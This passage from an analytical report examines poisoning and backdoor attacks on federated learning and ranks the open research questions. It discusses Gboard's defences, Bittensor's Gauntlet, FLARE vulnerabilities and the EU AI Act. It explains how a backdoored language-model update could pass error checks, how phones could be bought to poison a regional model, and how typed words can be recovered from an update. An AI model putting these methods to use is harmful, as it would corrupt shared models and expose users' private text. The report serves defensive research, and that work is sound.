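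In 2025, developers on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays contributors in digital tokens, reported training a 1.2-billion-parameter model from updates that anyone could submit after registering. Their system, Gauntlet, measures the model's error before and after applying an update and rewards contributors whose updates reduce the error.

Both descriptions come from the operators, and completing a run doesn't show how well it would resist a deliberate attack. A test like Gauntlet's should reject updates that make the model worse on ordinary text, but a backdoor needn't do that. The poisoned models that Souly and colleagues trained still wrote coherent text when the trigger was absent. A contributor could therefore train on the assigned text, add a few poisoned documents and submit an update that still reduces the measured error. The organiser could catch this by repeating the whole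 calculation, but repeating every contributor's calculation would use as much computing power as the contributors supplied.

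## What deployed systems and software show

Google, Apple and Meta have published papers about how they train models on their customers' phones. These papers are the best evidence of which defences companies have adopted, the fifth criterion for maturity. But each company describes its own system, mostly to explain how it protects customers' privacy. Google's papers are the most detailed, and they say little about customers who might attack the model.

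### Google's keyboard

*Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) describes a server that averages updates from hundreds to thousands of phones in each round. Every phone sends an attestation token, which the server checks to keep out botnets (networks of devices under an attacker's control). *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports on more than twenty language models trained with 6,500 phones per round. Each phone shortens its update if it exceeds a maximum length, and the server adds random noise with a standard deviation of seven times that length.

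Google limits the length of updates for privacy. The limit could also work as norm bounding, the simple defence that did well in the simulations by Shejwalkar and colleagues. But each phone applies the limit to its own update, so an attacker who had rewritten the phone's software could skip that step. The server could check the length of any update it can see, but the published algorithm doesn't do this. Secure aggregation would hide the length from the server. The version that uses it permits numbers large enough to hold the sum of all 6,500 updates, so for each parameter a compromised phone could send about 6,500 times the largest value an honest phone is allowed to send.

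Google therefore depends heavily on attestation, but neither paper reports how many phones fail the check or whether anyone has tried to get past it.

Gboard's size also protects it less than Shejwalkar and colleagues assumed. They reasoned that an attacker would need a share of about a billion phones, but Google trains separate models for different languages and countries. Xu and colleagues estimate that 16.6 million phones were available to train Brazil's next-word model and only 830,000 to train Portugal's. In Portugal, the proposed ceiling of 0.01% is 83 phones, which would cost about $2,100 at $25 each. Training took 530 rounds, so a typical phone would have taken part about four times, with a reported maximum of eight. The attacker would still have to pass attestation and make the phones look Portuguese, but the price of the phones would be a small obstacle.

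Some of Google's privacy measures would also make an attack harder to investigate. According to Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, the server discards the attestation token and the phone's internet address before combining the updates, and doesn't log individual updates. It therefore couldn't use a defence such as FLDetector, which follows each client over time. Engineers can access the model after each round, so they could return to an earlier version if they discovered a backdoor, but they couldn't trace the phones it came from.

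### Recovering typed words from an update

The main independent study of Gboard concerns privacy. In *Two Models are Better than One*, Suliman and Leith (2022) extracted the next-word model from the app and trained it on between 16 and 256 short text messages from a public collection to imitate a phone's update realistically. They then tried to recover the messages using only the model before and after training, as a curious server operator could.

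The model assigns a probability to each of the 9,502 entries in its dictionary, and its last layer has one bias for each entry. If the model gave word $k$ a probability of $p_k$, the gradient for that word's bias $b_k$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b_k} = \begin{cases} p_k - 1 & \text{if the user typed word } k \text{ next} \\ p_k & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $L$ is the model's error. Training moves each bias against its gradient, so the biases of typed words generally rise and all the others fall. The server only has to list the ones that rose. For example, with a step size of 0.001 and a probability of 0.005, a typed word's bias rises by 0.000995. When Suliman and Leith trained the model on a single six-word sentence, exactly six biases stood out, each having changed by almost 0.001. (The paper prints these changes as negative, which reverses the sign but doesn't affect the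 attack.)

Suliman and Leith put the recovered words in order by having the trained model build sentences from those words alone. They kept the sentences to which the trained model assigned a much higher probability than the original model did.

The attack recovered words about as well with 256 messages as with 16, but its recovery of whole sentences depended more on how the phone trained. The clearest results came after 50 to 1,000 passes through the data, whereas Google's published algorithm makes one. After a single training step, the attack sometimes recovered good sentences if the server first exaggerated the update. Adding noise on the phone stopped the attack only when there was enough noise to ruin the model. Names and slang that weren't in the dictionary came out as blanks, which gives users some protection.

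Suliman and Leith didn't intercept any real updates, and an outsider would have needed access to Google's servers to do so. Their study shows what Google could have learned from an individual update, but not whether anyone there inspected one. They also wrote that Gboard did not use secure aggregation at the time. In June 2023 Google launched a US English next-word model that combined secure aggregation with differential privacy, and Xu and colleagues report doing the same for Spanish in Spain. But they found training with secure aggregation notably slower, and only these two of their more than twenty models used it. For the rest, users had to rely on Google's internal access controls, because the server added the noise for differential privacy only after receiving the updates.

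The formal differential privacy guarantees were also fairly weak. For several models $\varepsilon$ was about 9, so one phone's data could make an outcome about 8,000 times more likely without violating the guarantee. This is a worst-case limit, and the real leakage is probably much smaller.

### Training inside sealed hardware

Google has since changed how it trains Gboard's models. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, describe a system in which phones upload their training data in encrypted form and enclaves on the server do all the training. It works as follows:

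1. Google records the training program, and the software that will run it, in a public log.
2. Each phone checks the log, encrypts its data and uploads it once. The encryption key comes from a service that itself runs in enclaves.
3. That service gives the decryption key only to enclaves running the approved software and program.
4. The enclaves train the model and release only results to which the program has added noise.

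Google used this approach for simpler tasks first. *Improving Gboard language models via private federated analytics* (Sun and Sun, 2024) describes using secure hardware to help find words missing from Gboard's dictionaries. InfoQ (2025) reported that Google was finding new words this way in more than 900 languages.

Under the usual definition, this is no longer federated learning, because the raw data leaves the phone. Google researchers had already proposed a broader definition in *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024). This definition requires clients to keep control of their data and of which programs may use it, but they don't have to do the training themselves.

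| | Earlier Gboard system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| What the phone sends | An update | Encrypted training data |
| Where the length limit applies | On the phone | In the enclaves |
| Who can inspect the server's program | Google | Anyone |
| Phones that contributed to a Japanese model | 8.5 million in 38 days | 17.8 million in about six days |
| What a hostile phone can falsify | Its data or its update | Its data |

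The last row is an inference from the design, since Daly, Xiao and colleagues write about privacy and describe no defence against poisoned uploads. The design could still be a substantial improvement. A hostile phone can no longer send an update of arbitrary size, and because it uploads only once, before training starts, it can't adjust its attack during training. Such a phone is close to the weaker of the two attackers that Shejwalkar and colleagues considered practical. The attacker does gain one advantage, because the program and any defences in it are public.

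The enclaves could also run a robust aggregation rule, but if an attack got past it, Google's engineers still couldn't inspect the data to find out what had happened.

Google tested an English model from the new system on live users, with 3.5 million phones in each group. People typed about as well with it as with the existing model, although its privacy budget was a third as large. The privacy budget limits what the model can reveal about any one phone's data. Training took three weeks instead of two months. So far Google has used the system only for models of up to 10 million parameters, less than a hundredth the size of the language models in recent poisoning experiments.

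Outsiders can now check much more of what Google claims, but they have to trust AMD and Intel hardware. Daly, Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that current enclaves have known security limitations. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024), which set out the design, cites an attack called WeSee that broke the AMD technology Google uses. Users also depend on the software on their phones to check the public log properly.

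### Apple, Meta, banks and hospitals

Apple originally built its system to test and adjust models already on customers' devices, and added federated training of neural networks later (Paulik, Seigel and colleagues, 2021, *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization*). Daly, Xiao and colleagues report that Apple has used the system for models in Siri's speech recognition and Apple's keyboard.

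Meta's system, Papaya, can train in rounds or asynchronously, where each phone sends its update whenever it is ready. *Green Federated Learning* (2023) reports that the system runs on millions of devices. It uses federated averaging for training in rounds and FedBuff for asynchronous training. Asynchronous updates may start from different versions of the model, which gives honest updates another reason to differ and could make false ones harder to spot. Papaya combines updates inside enclaves, but *Papaya* (2021) left differential privacy as future work.

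There is less evidence about organisations that train together. Daly, Xiao and colleagues cite work on hospital records and a fraud-detection system for banks as examples. The hospital paper reports on a competition to find better aggregation methods for outlining tumours, so it isn't evidence of routine use. Daly, Xiao and colleagues also describe Intel's OpenFL, which can run enclaves at each participating organisation so that the server can confirm which program produced an update before accepting it. This would stop a hospital from rewriting its update, but not from training on false data. It suits hospitals better than phones because each hospital can install the right hardware.

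### What the available software offers

Chen and colleagues, who found in simulations that backdoors were less reliable under practical conditions, also compared 14 existing platforms that organisations can use instead of building their own systems. All 14 offer federated averaging. Only IBM FL, Alibaba's FedScope and Flower list a robust aggregation rule, in each case Krum, Bulyan or both. The other 11 list no security guarantee. One of them, FATE, comes from the Chinese bank WeBank, and Chen and colleagues call it the first industrial-grade open-source platform for federated learning. Most of the other aggregation methods in the comparison, such as FedProx and SCAFFOLD, deal with differences between clients, not attackers.

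The comparison is weaker evidence about deployed systems than it appears from those numbers. It classifies six of the platforms, including Flower, as simulators only. Of the eight meant for real use, two have a robust rule. The comparison also omits Papaya, OpenFL and NVIDIA FLARE, a platform that Roth and colleagues used for the fraud-detection system. A platform's feature list doesn't show which features its users turn on. Krum is optional, and an operator might reasonably leave it off, given how much it reduced accuracy in some simulations without an attacker.

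At least one entry on privacy also seems incomplete. Chen and colleagues list only differential privacy for TFF, Google's simulator, but Zhang, Ramage and colleagues cite a TFF component that combines differential privacy with secure aggregation. Chen and colleagues also count five of the nine industrial platforms as lacking secure aggregation, but two of those five offer multi-party computation, the broader family of methods to which secure aggregation belongs. This software changes with each release, so anyone choosing a platform would need to check its current documentation.

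### Ordinary software flaws

Poisoning studies assume that the server's software works correctly and that attackers can influence the model only through what they send, but public vulnerability records show that this isn't always true. In 2022, NVIDIA fixed two critical flaws in FLARE, each rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity. Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes them in *CVE-2022-31604* (2022) and *CVE-2022-34668* (2022). Both involved unsafe deserialisation, which means that the software rebuilt data from a message without checking that the message was harmless. An attacker with network access but no account might have been able to run their own code on the machine.

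The same type of flaw appeared again in 2026. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24186* records that in FLARE versions before 2.7.2 a malicious message could lead to code execution, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24186* (2026) scores it 8.8. Cybersecurity Help's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data in NVIDIA FLARE SDK* (2026) reports no known public exploit and rates the flaw medium, but its rating is for an attacker who already has limited access, which a participating organisation might well have. Another bulletin, Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026050642* (2026), describes a flaw in FLARE's dashboard that let a remote attacker bypass access controls and gain greater privileges.

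An attacker who can run code on the server doesn't need to control a particular share of the clients. They could change the model directly, switch off the aggregation rule, or read any model updates that cryptography doesn't hide. Theorems about robust aggregation don't cover this because they assume an honest server. A group of ten hospitals might gain more from installing software updates promptly than from combining model updates with a median instead of an average.

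These flaws show that part of federated learning's security already has the kind of public record that mature fields keep. The record gives the affected versions, the type of fault and its severity, and users can act on it. The flaws don't show that FLARE is less secure than Flower or FATE, since a product can have more recorded flaws simply because more people have examined it.

### The missing record of poisoning

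Poisoning has no comparable record. No confirmed case of anyone poisoning a production federated system has appeared in news coverage, although an incident database or a company's files might contain one. Articles about data poisoning tend to rely on experiments. For example, ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* cites the finding that 250 documents can plant a backdoor, then describes how poisoned data could harm a business.

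Attackers may rarely have tried to attack deployed federated learning systems. Most of what Google has published about its own systems concerns keyboards, and there is little money in making a keyboard suggest the wrong word. Infected phones also have more profitable uses, as Shejwalkar and colleagues argued. This explanation is plausible for Gboard but less so for a fraud-detection model, since a criminal could profit directly if the model learned to ignore certain payments. But attacks on such a model may also be rare, because it has few participants and they know one another.

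Defences may also have worked. Gboard uses attestation, large training rounds and noise, and Google compares new models with existing ones on live users before releasing them. A model badly damaged by an untargeted attack would probably fail that comparison. But without figures for rejected phones or failed attacks, outsiders can't tell whether these defences have stopped attacks or have never been tested.

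Operators could also have missed an attack. A backdoor that affects a few rare phrases wouldn't show up in average typing speed. Even an untargeted attack could be mistaken for an ordinary problem. When Xu and colleagues trained a German model with an automatically adjusted length limit, the model made no progress for the first 1,000 rounds, which they attributed to the method. In another test, users picked a private US English model's suggestions 0.39% less often than those of the model it replaced. A poisoning attack with an effect that small would be very hard to distinguish from the effect of the privacy protections.

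Finally, a company that found an attack might not disclose it. Vulnerability catalogues list product flaws that customers need to patch, so they are poorly suited to a poisoned model that only its owner can replace. Publishing the details could also embarrass the company and help other attackers.

The available evidence isn't enough to tell which of these explanations is true, and more than one may be. Poor detection is the easiest one for a company to test internally. Xu and colleagues mention that in 2020 other researchers audited production language models to see whether they had memorised users' text. An operator could run a similar audit for poisoning by having its own test phones attack a model it doesn't plan to release, then checking whether its usual monitoring detects the attack.

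## How researchers, practitioners and regulators would rank the open questions

Researchers can't run every useful experiment, and operators can't fix every weakness at once, so both have to set priorities. Many have published their views in research agendas and surveys. These are evidence of what informed people consider important, but a problem may be listed without being urgent, or left out because the authors work on something else.

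### The 2021 agenda

The survey by Avent and colleagues, which other researchers usually cite as Kairouz et al., contains a detailed agenda of open problems. It grew out of a two-day workshop at Google's Seattle office in June 2019, where participants saw the need for such a survey. The March 2021 version has 59 authors from 25 institutions, and 23 of the authors list Google Research as an affiliation, including Peter Kairouz and Brendan McMahan, who planned and edited the paper. The authors acknowledge that their open problems "reflect the interests and backgrounds of the authors". They assume training on phones unless they state otherwise, and they leave out legal and business questions.

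Their chapter on attacks and failures ends with six areas for further work:

- How data poisoning compares with model poisoning, and when the two differ.
- How attacks during training make the finished model easier to fool with manipulated inputs.
- How to use adversarial training on phones. This method trains a model on manipulated inputs so that it learns to resist them, but it can take many passes through the data, and a federated model may see each phone's examples only a few times.
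- How engineers can find faults in data that they can't inspect.
- How to reject harmful updates without also rejecting those of unusual but honest users.
- How to combine cryptography that hides updates with methods that check them.

Avent and colleagues don't rank these areas, though their wording hints at priorities. They call the comparison of data and model poisoning "particularly important" in federated learning, and consider it "of fundamental interest" to find defences that work under secure aggregation. Their chapter on privacy describes strong protection against a dishonest server as a "significant open problem". Yet their chapter on attacks leaves out servers that damage the model, because they think research on this looks much the same for ordinary distributed training.

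Later work has partly answered several of these questions. Karimireddy and colleagues' lower bound shows that attackers limited to false data can still do some damage, and that a server sometimes can't both protect unusual users and keep attackers out. RoFL and EIFFeL can check some properties of hidden updates, and CafCor loses less accuracy than earlier ways of combining privacy with robustness. Google's enclaves address part of the dishonest-server problem.

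The question about faulty data already had a partial answer. Avent and colleagues cite a 2019 method in which clients use differential privacy while jointly training a model to generate artificial examples. If a bug in the phones' software inverted every picture, the artificial pictures might come out inverted too, and an engineer could spot the problem without seeing anyone's photographs. Avent and colleagues expect accidental failures like this to be less damaging than attacks but possibly more common. Researchers seem to have made the least progress on the two questions about manipulated inputs. Raj P V and colleagues found in 2026 that research had mostly concentrated on backdoors and poisoning.

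### Lists from 2025 and 2026

*On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (August 2025) covers 217 papers selected from 2,002. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues call for scalable, adaptive and energy-efficient methods that work when clients differ and conditions change. Almost any engineer would agree with these goals, so they give little help in choosing between problems. The review includes only papers with an impact score above 5, which probably favours topics that were already popular.

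Their account of earlier surveys is also unreliable. They write that only one of 16 surveys attempts to cover both privacy and security, but their table lists 15 earlier surveys and shows that at least one fully covers both.

The list from Raj P V and colleagues is more specific. They recommend work on six things:

- Using causal inference, a set of methods for separating causes from coincidences, to distinguish attackers from honest clients with unusual data.
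- Replacing fixed limits, such as a preset maximum update length, with limits that respond to conditions.
- Building systems that notice damage, isolate the affected part of the model and repair it without a restart.
- Combining neural networks with logical rules, so that people can verify decisions in areas such as healthcare.
- Designing defences for data other than images.
- Preparing for quantum computers, which could break much of today's encryption and might also train models.

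The six directions that Raj P V and colleagues propose aren't in order of importance, and some are much more speculative than others. Causal inference could help only if the server also had information from elsewhere, because of the bound that Karimireddy and colleagues proved. Raj P V and colleagues complain about inconsistent evaluations, but their directions include neither better evaluation nor the question of how many clients an attacker could realistically control. They observe that researchers have paid less attention to heterogeneity and reliable aggregation than to attacks and defences, and that most studies test only one kind of uneven data.

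### Likely attacks or worst-case attacks

None of these lists gives a way to choose between its entries. Chen and colleagues recommend starting with attacks that are likely in working systems. In their example, a server picks 10 of 100 clients at random for a round, and the attack requires at least four of those 10 to be hostile. They calculate that the attacker would have to control at least 71 of the 100 clients to have a 99% chance of getting four. An attacker with that much control has already taken over the system, so an operator would learn little from studying this attack.

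The best argument for this principle is that a defence has drawbacks every day it runs, even if no attack ever comes. In simulations by Shejwalkar and colleagues, Krum reduced accuracy far more than any attack they considered realistic. Chen and colleagues suggest that operators have ignored most published defences because the defences are complex, take too much computation or require extra infrastructure.

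The main objection is that nobody has measured how likely these attacks are. An attack's expected harm is its probability in a given year multiplied by the harm it would do. If an operator knows only that the probability is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10, the expected harm varies by a factor of 1,000, which could move the attack from the bottom of the operator's list to the top. Attackers also react to defences, so an unlikely attack may become likely once the operator has blocked an easier one.

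A second principle is to start with whatever could do the most harm. It is most appealing when the number of attackers is unknown. Avent and colleagues point out that an effective defence against attackers who can see the model and rewrite their updates would also stop attackers who can't see it or can only corrupt data. The defender wouldn't have to guess which kind of attacker to expect. The principle also suits small groups, because among ten hospitals of equal weight, even the smallest possible attack involves a tenth of the clients.

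But planning for the worst case still requires guessing the maximum number of attackers, because rules such as Krum need that number. Avent and colleagues suspect that the Byzantine model assumes too strong an attacker for data poisoning, and that a rule designed for weaker attackers might protect the trained model better.

### Measurement before new defences

It may be better to improve the tests before designing more defences. The audits and re-tests showed that an ordinary choice, such as how to divide data among simulated clients, can determine whether a defence appears to work, so until the tests improve, each new defence mostly adds another claim to check.

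Mat Weldon, a data scientist at Britain's Office for National Statistics, said that it is easier to design a new federated system than to "red team" it, which means attacking it on the owner's behalf to find its weaknesses. He was interviewed for *Implementation Challenges in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024), a report by the British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (RTAU). Each new system has many parts and is built differently, so someone has to test every part again. If he is right, designers will keep producing systems faster than testers can examine them.

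The objection is that better tests don't protect anyone by themselves, and some protections needn't wait for them. A hospital can install a fix for a critical flaw in its server software today. Benchmarks also contain only known attacks, so researchers may design defences that pass the benchmark and fail elsewhere. Some of the most important measurements, such as how many fake phones an attacker could enrol, can't come from a benchmark.

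### Promises that outsiders can check

Daly and colleagues, who all worked at Google when they published *Federated Learning in Practice* in 2024, put more weight on whether users can verify an operator's promises. They call this one of three main challenges, along with the size of modern models and the difficulty of coordinating millions of phones. They also compare typical practice in 2017–2020 with that in 2021–2024 on four privacy principles. They report that systems came to collect less information about individuals, anonymise results better and, in some cases, let users inspect the source code. They report no change in the fourth principle, verifiability.

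Google has trained more than thirty Gboard language models with formal differential privacy guarantees, which range from fairly strong ($\varepsilon = 0.994$) to weak ($\varepsilon = 13.69$). All these guarantees depend on Google's server actually adding the noise, which users can't check.

Google trained another model, for selecting text on Android phones, with less reliance on the server. Each phone added a little noise, and secure aggregation hid the individual updates. But the noise was too small for a meaningful formal guarantee, so Google had to test the model for memorised data instead. Google's other model had a formal guarantee, but it required users to trust the server.

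Verification could be ranked first because many other protections, including robust aggregation and server-added noise, depend on the server's honesty. In 2021 Avent and colleagues called the infrastructure for linking approved programs to specific privacy properties "still immature". Google's public log and enclaves have since provided one working example.

Verification can show that the server ran the promised program, but that program may still be easy to poison. None of the four principles concerns clients who attack the model. However, Daly and colleagues want clients and servers to check each other's software, which would also make it harder for a client to alter its update. Their priorities suit a company whose users have to trust it. Banks or hospitals that train a model together can sign contracts with penalties for misconduct, so they may have less need for technical proof.

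### What the law requires

Laws can also settle priorities by making some protections compulsory. *Federated Learning Priorities Under the European Union Artificial Intelligence Act* (Woisetschläger et al., 2024), cited in *Combining Federated Learning and Control* (2024), applies this idea to federated learning. The best argument for letting laws set priorities is that an operator can dispute the likelihood of an attack, but a system that doesn't meet its legal duties may have to stay off the market.

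Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks such as data poisoning, manipulated inputs and attacks on confidentiality. The article also mentions model poisoning, but uses the term for tampering with pre-trained components, so it is unclear whether the term covers a client that rewrites its update. The general duty of robustness might cover this case.

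An EU law that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The main objection is that the law classifies systems by use, which may have little to do with how exposed their training is to attack. Annex III of the Act classes credit scoring as high-risk but exempts financial fraud detection, even though criminals have an obvious motive to poison those models. The word "appropriate" also leaves providers to judge how many attackers to plan for.

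Privacy law has affected federated learning sooner. *The Federation Strikes Back* (2024), a survey of privacy attacks and policy, describes the strict obligations that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation places on organisations handling personal data. It also lists American laws on financial and medical data, which it says give consumers only limited protection when companies use AI. In the Swedish hospital pilot, the regulator warned about leaks of patient data, not poisoning. An operator guided by the law might therefore work on leaks long before poisoning.

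### Views from practice

The interviews RTAU published are informative but involve only four people from three organisations, all of them winners of a British and American prize for privacy technology. Xiaowei Huang and Yi Dong of the University of Liverpool said that researchers have no formal model for describing different assumptions about attackers, which makes it hard to compare methods. Michael Fenton of Trūata, a data-privacy company, said that small flaws in a system's overall design can cause privacy breaches, and that these flaws typically arise because designers save time and money by adding protections to an old system. His concern fits the recorded flaws in NVIDIA FLARE better than it fits most academic work on aggregation.

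Larger surveys cover machine-learning security in general. For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse and colleagues described specific attacks to 139 practitioners and asked whether each was relevant to their work and why. Some practitioners gave reasons that suggested low risk, such as holding no sensitive data or replacing models quickly. Others had misunderstood the attack or thought security was someone else's responsibility. A low rating can therefore mean that the threat is small or that the respondent has not properly considered it.

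*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), based on a survey of 271 practitioners, offers a more reassuring explanation. Practitioners may worry little because companies give outsiders little access to their models, which leaves few ways to attack them. This explanation is reasonable for a model that a company trains and runs on its own servers, but it doesn't apply to federated learning, where the server sends the model to every client it selects.

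The American standards agency NIST has concentrated on terminology. Its report *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks by the type of learning, the stage at which they happen, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, but doesn't rank them by urgency. It covers federated learning, and NIST intends the report to inform later standards and practice guides.

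The AI Act's unusual meaning of "model poisoning" shows why shared terms are useful. They would let two researchers state their assumptions in the same words, which is part of what Huang and Dong asked for. But the researchers would still have to work out whose attacker is stronger and whose is more realistic.

### Six questions under five principles

The table gives this report's own ranking of six open questions under each principle, with 1 for the question to tackle first. The legal column assumes a high-risk system in the EU, such as a diagnostic model that several hospitals train together. Neighbouring ranks are often close, and a reader could reasonably swap some of them.

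| Open question | Likelihood in production | Worst-case harm | Sound measurement | Verifiable promises | Legal duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many clients could an attacker realistically control? | 2 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Do defences survive attackers who know them? | 6 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Can a server tell attackers from unusual honest clients? | 1 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Can a server check updates that it can't see? | 5 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
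| Can clients detect a dishonest server? | 4 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Can an operator repair a poisoned model? | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

How many attackers are realistic is the top question if the open questions are ranked by their importance for measurement, because every simulation has to include some number of attackers. It comes last if they are ranked by worst-case harm, because people use that criterion when they don't know the number. It also comes last if they are ranked by legal duty, because the AI Act names kinds of attack but doesn't specify how many attackers a system must withstand.

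Heterogeneity ranks first for likelihood because it affects almost every real system, even without an attack. But it ranks last for verifiable promises because proof that the server ran the right program doesn't show which clients were honest.

The problem of a dishonest server ranks first for worst-case harm because the server has more control over the model than any client. It also ranks first for the need to make promises verifiable, because the server's operator makes those promises. It ranks last for the need for better measurement because clients need proofs and secure hardware to protect them from a dishonest server more than they need better benchmarks.

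Checking hidden updates ranks first for legal duty because a hospital may have to both keep patients' data confidential and resist poisoning. It ranks low for likelihood because these duties conflict only when an operator hides updates and an attacker is present. Adaptive testing ranks last for likelihood, since not even a simple poisoning attack on a production system has been publicly confirmed. It ranks second for worst-case harm because an attacker who knows the defence is most likely to defeat it.

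Recovery always ranks between second and fourth. An operator may need it after an honest fault as well as after an attack, and Article 15 mentions responding to attacks and resolving them. Avent and colleagues did not list it among their six areas in 2021, but Raj P V and colleagues include it in 2026 as "self-healing". FedRecover performed poorly when Khan and colleagues re-tested it, which suggests that existing methods could be much improved.

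The order also depends on who is choosing. A company with a working system can patch its servers, limit the length of updates and attack its own test models without waiting for researchers to agree. Researchers have a stronger reason to start with adaptive tests and realistic estimates of how many clients an attacker could control, because other decisions depend on the answers. An operator needs such an estimate to judge how likely a serious attack is and to set the limit that Krum requires. A provider that has to take "appropriate" measures under the AI Act will need the same estimate, along with evidence that those measures still work against an attacker who knows about them.
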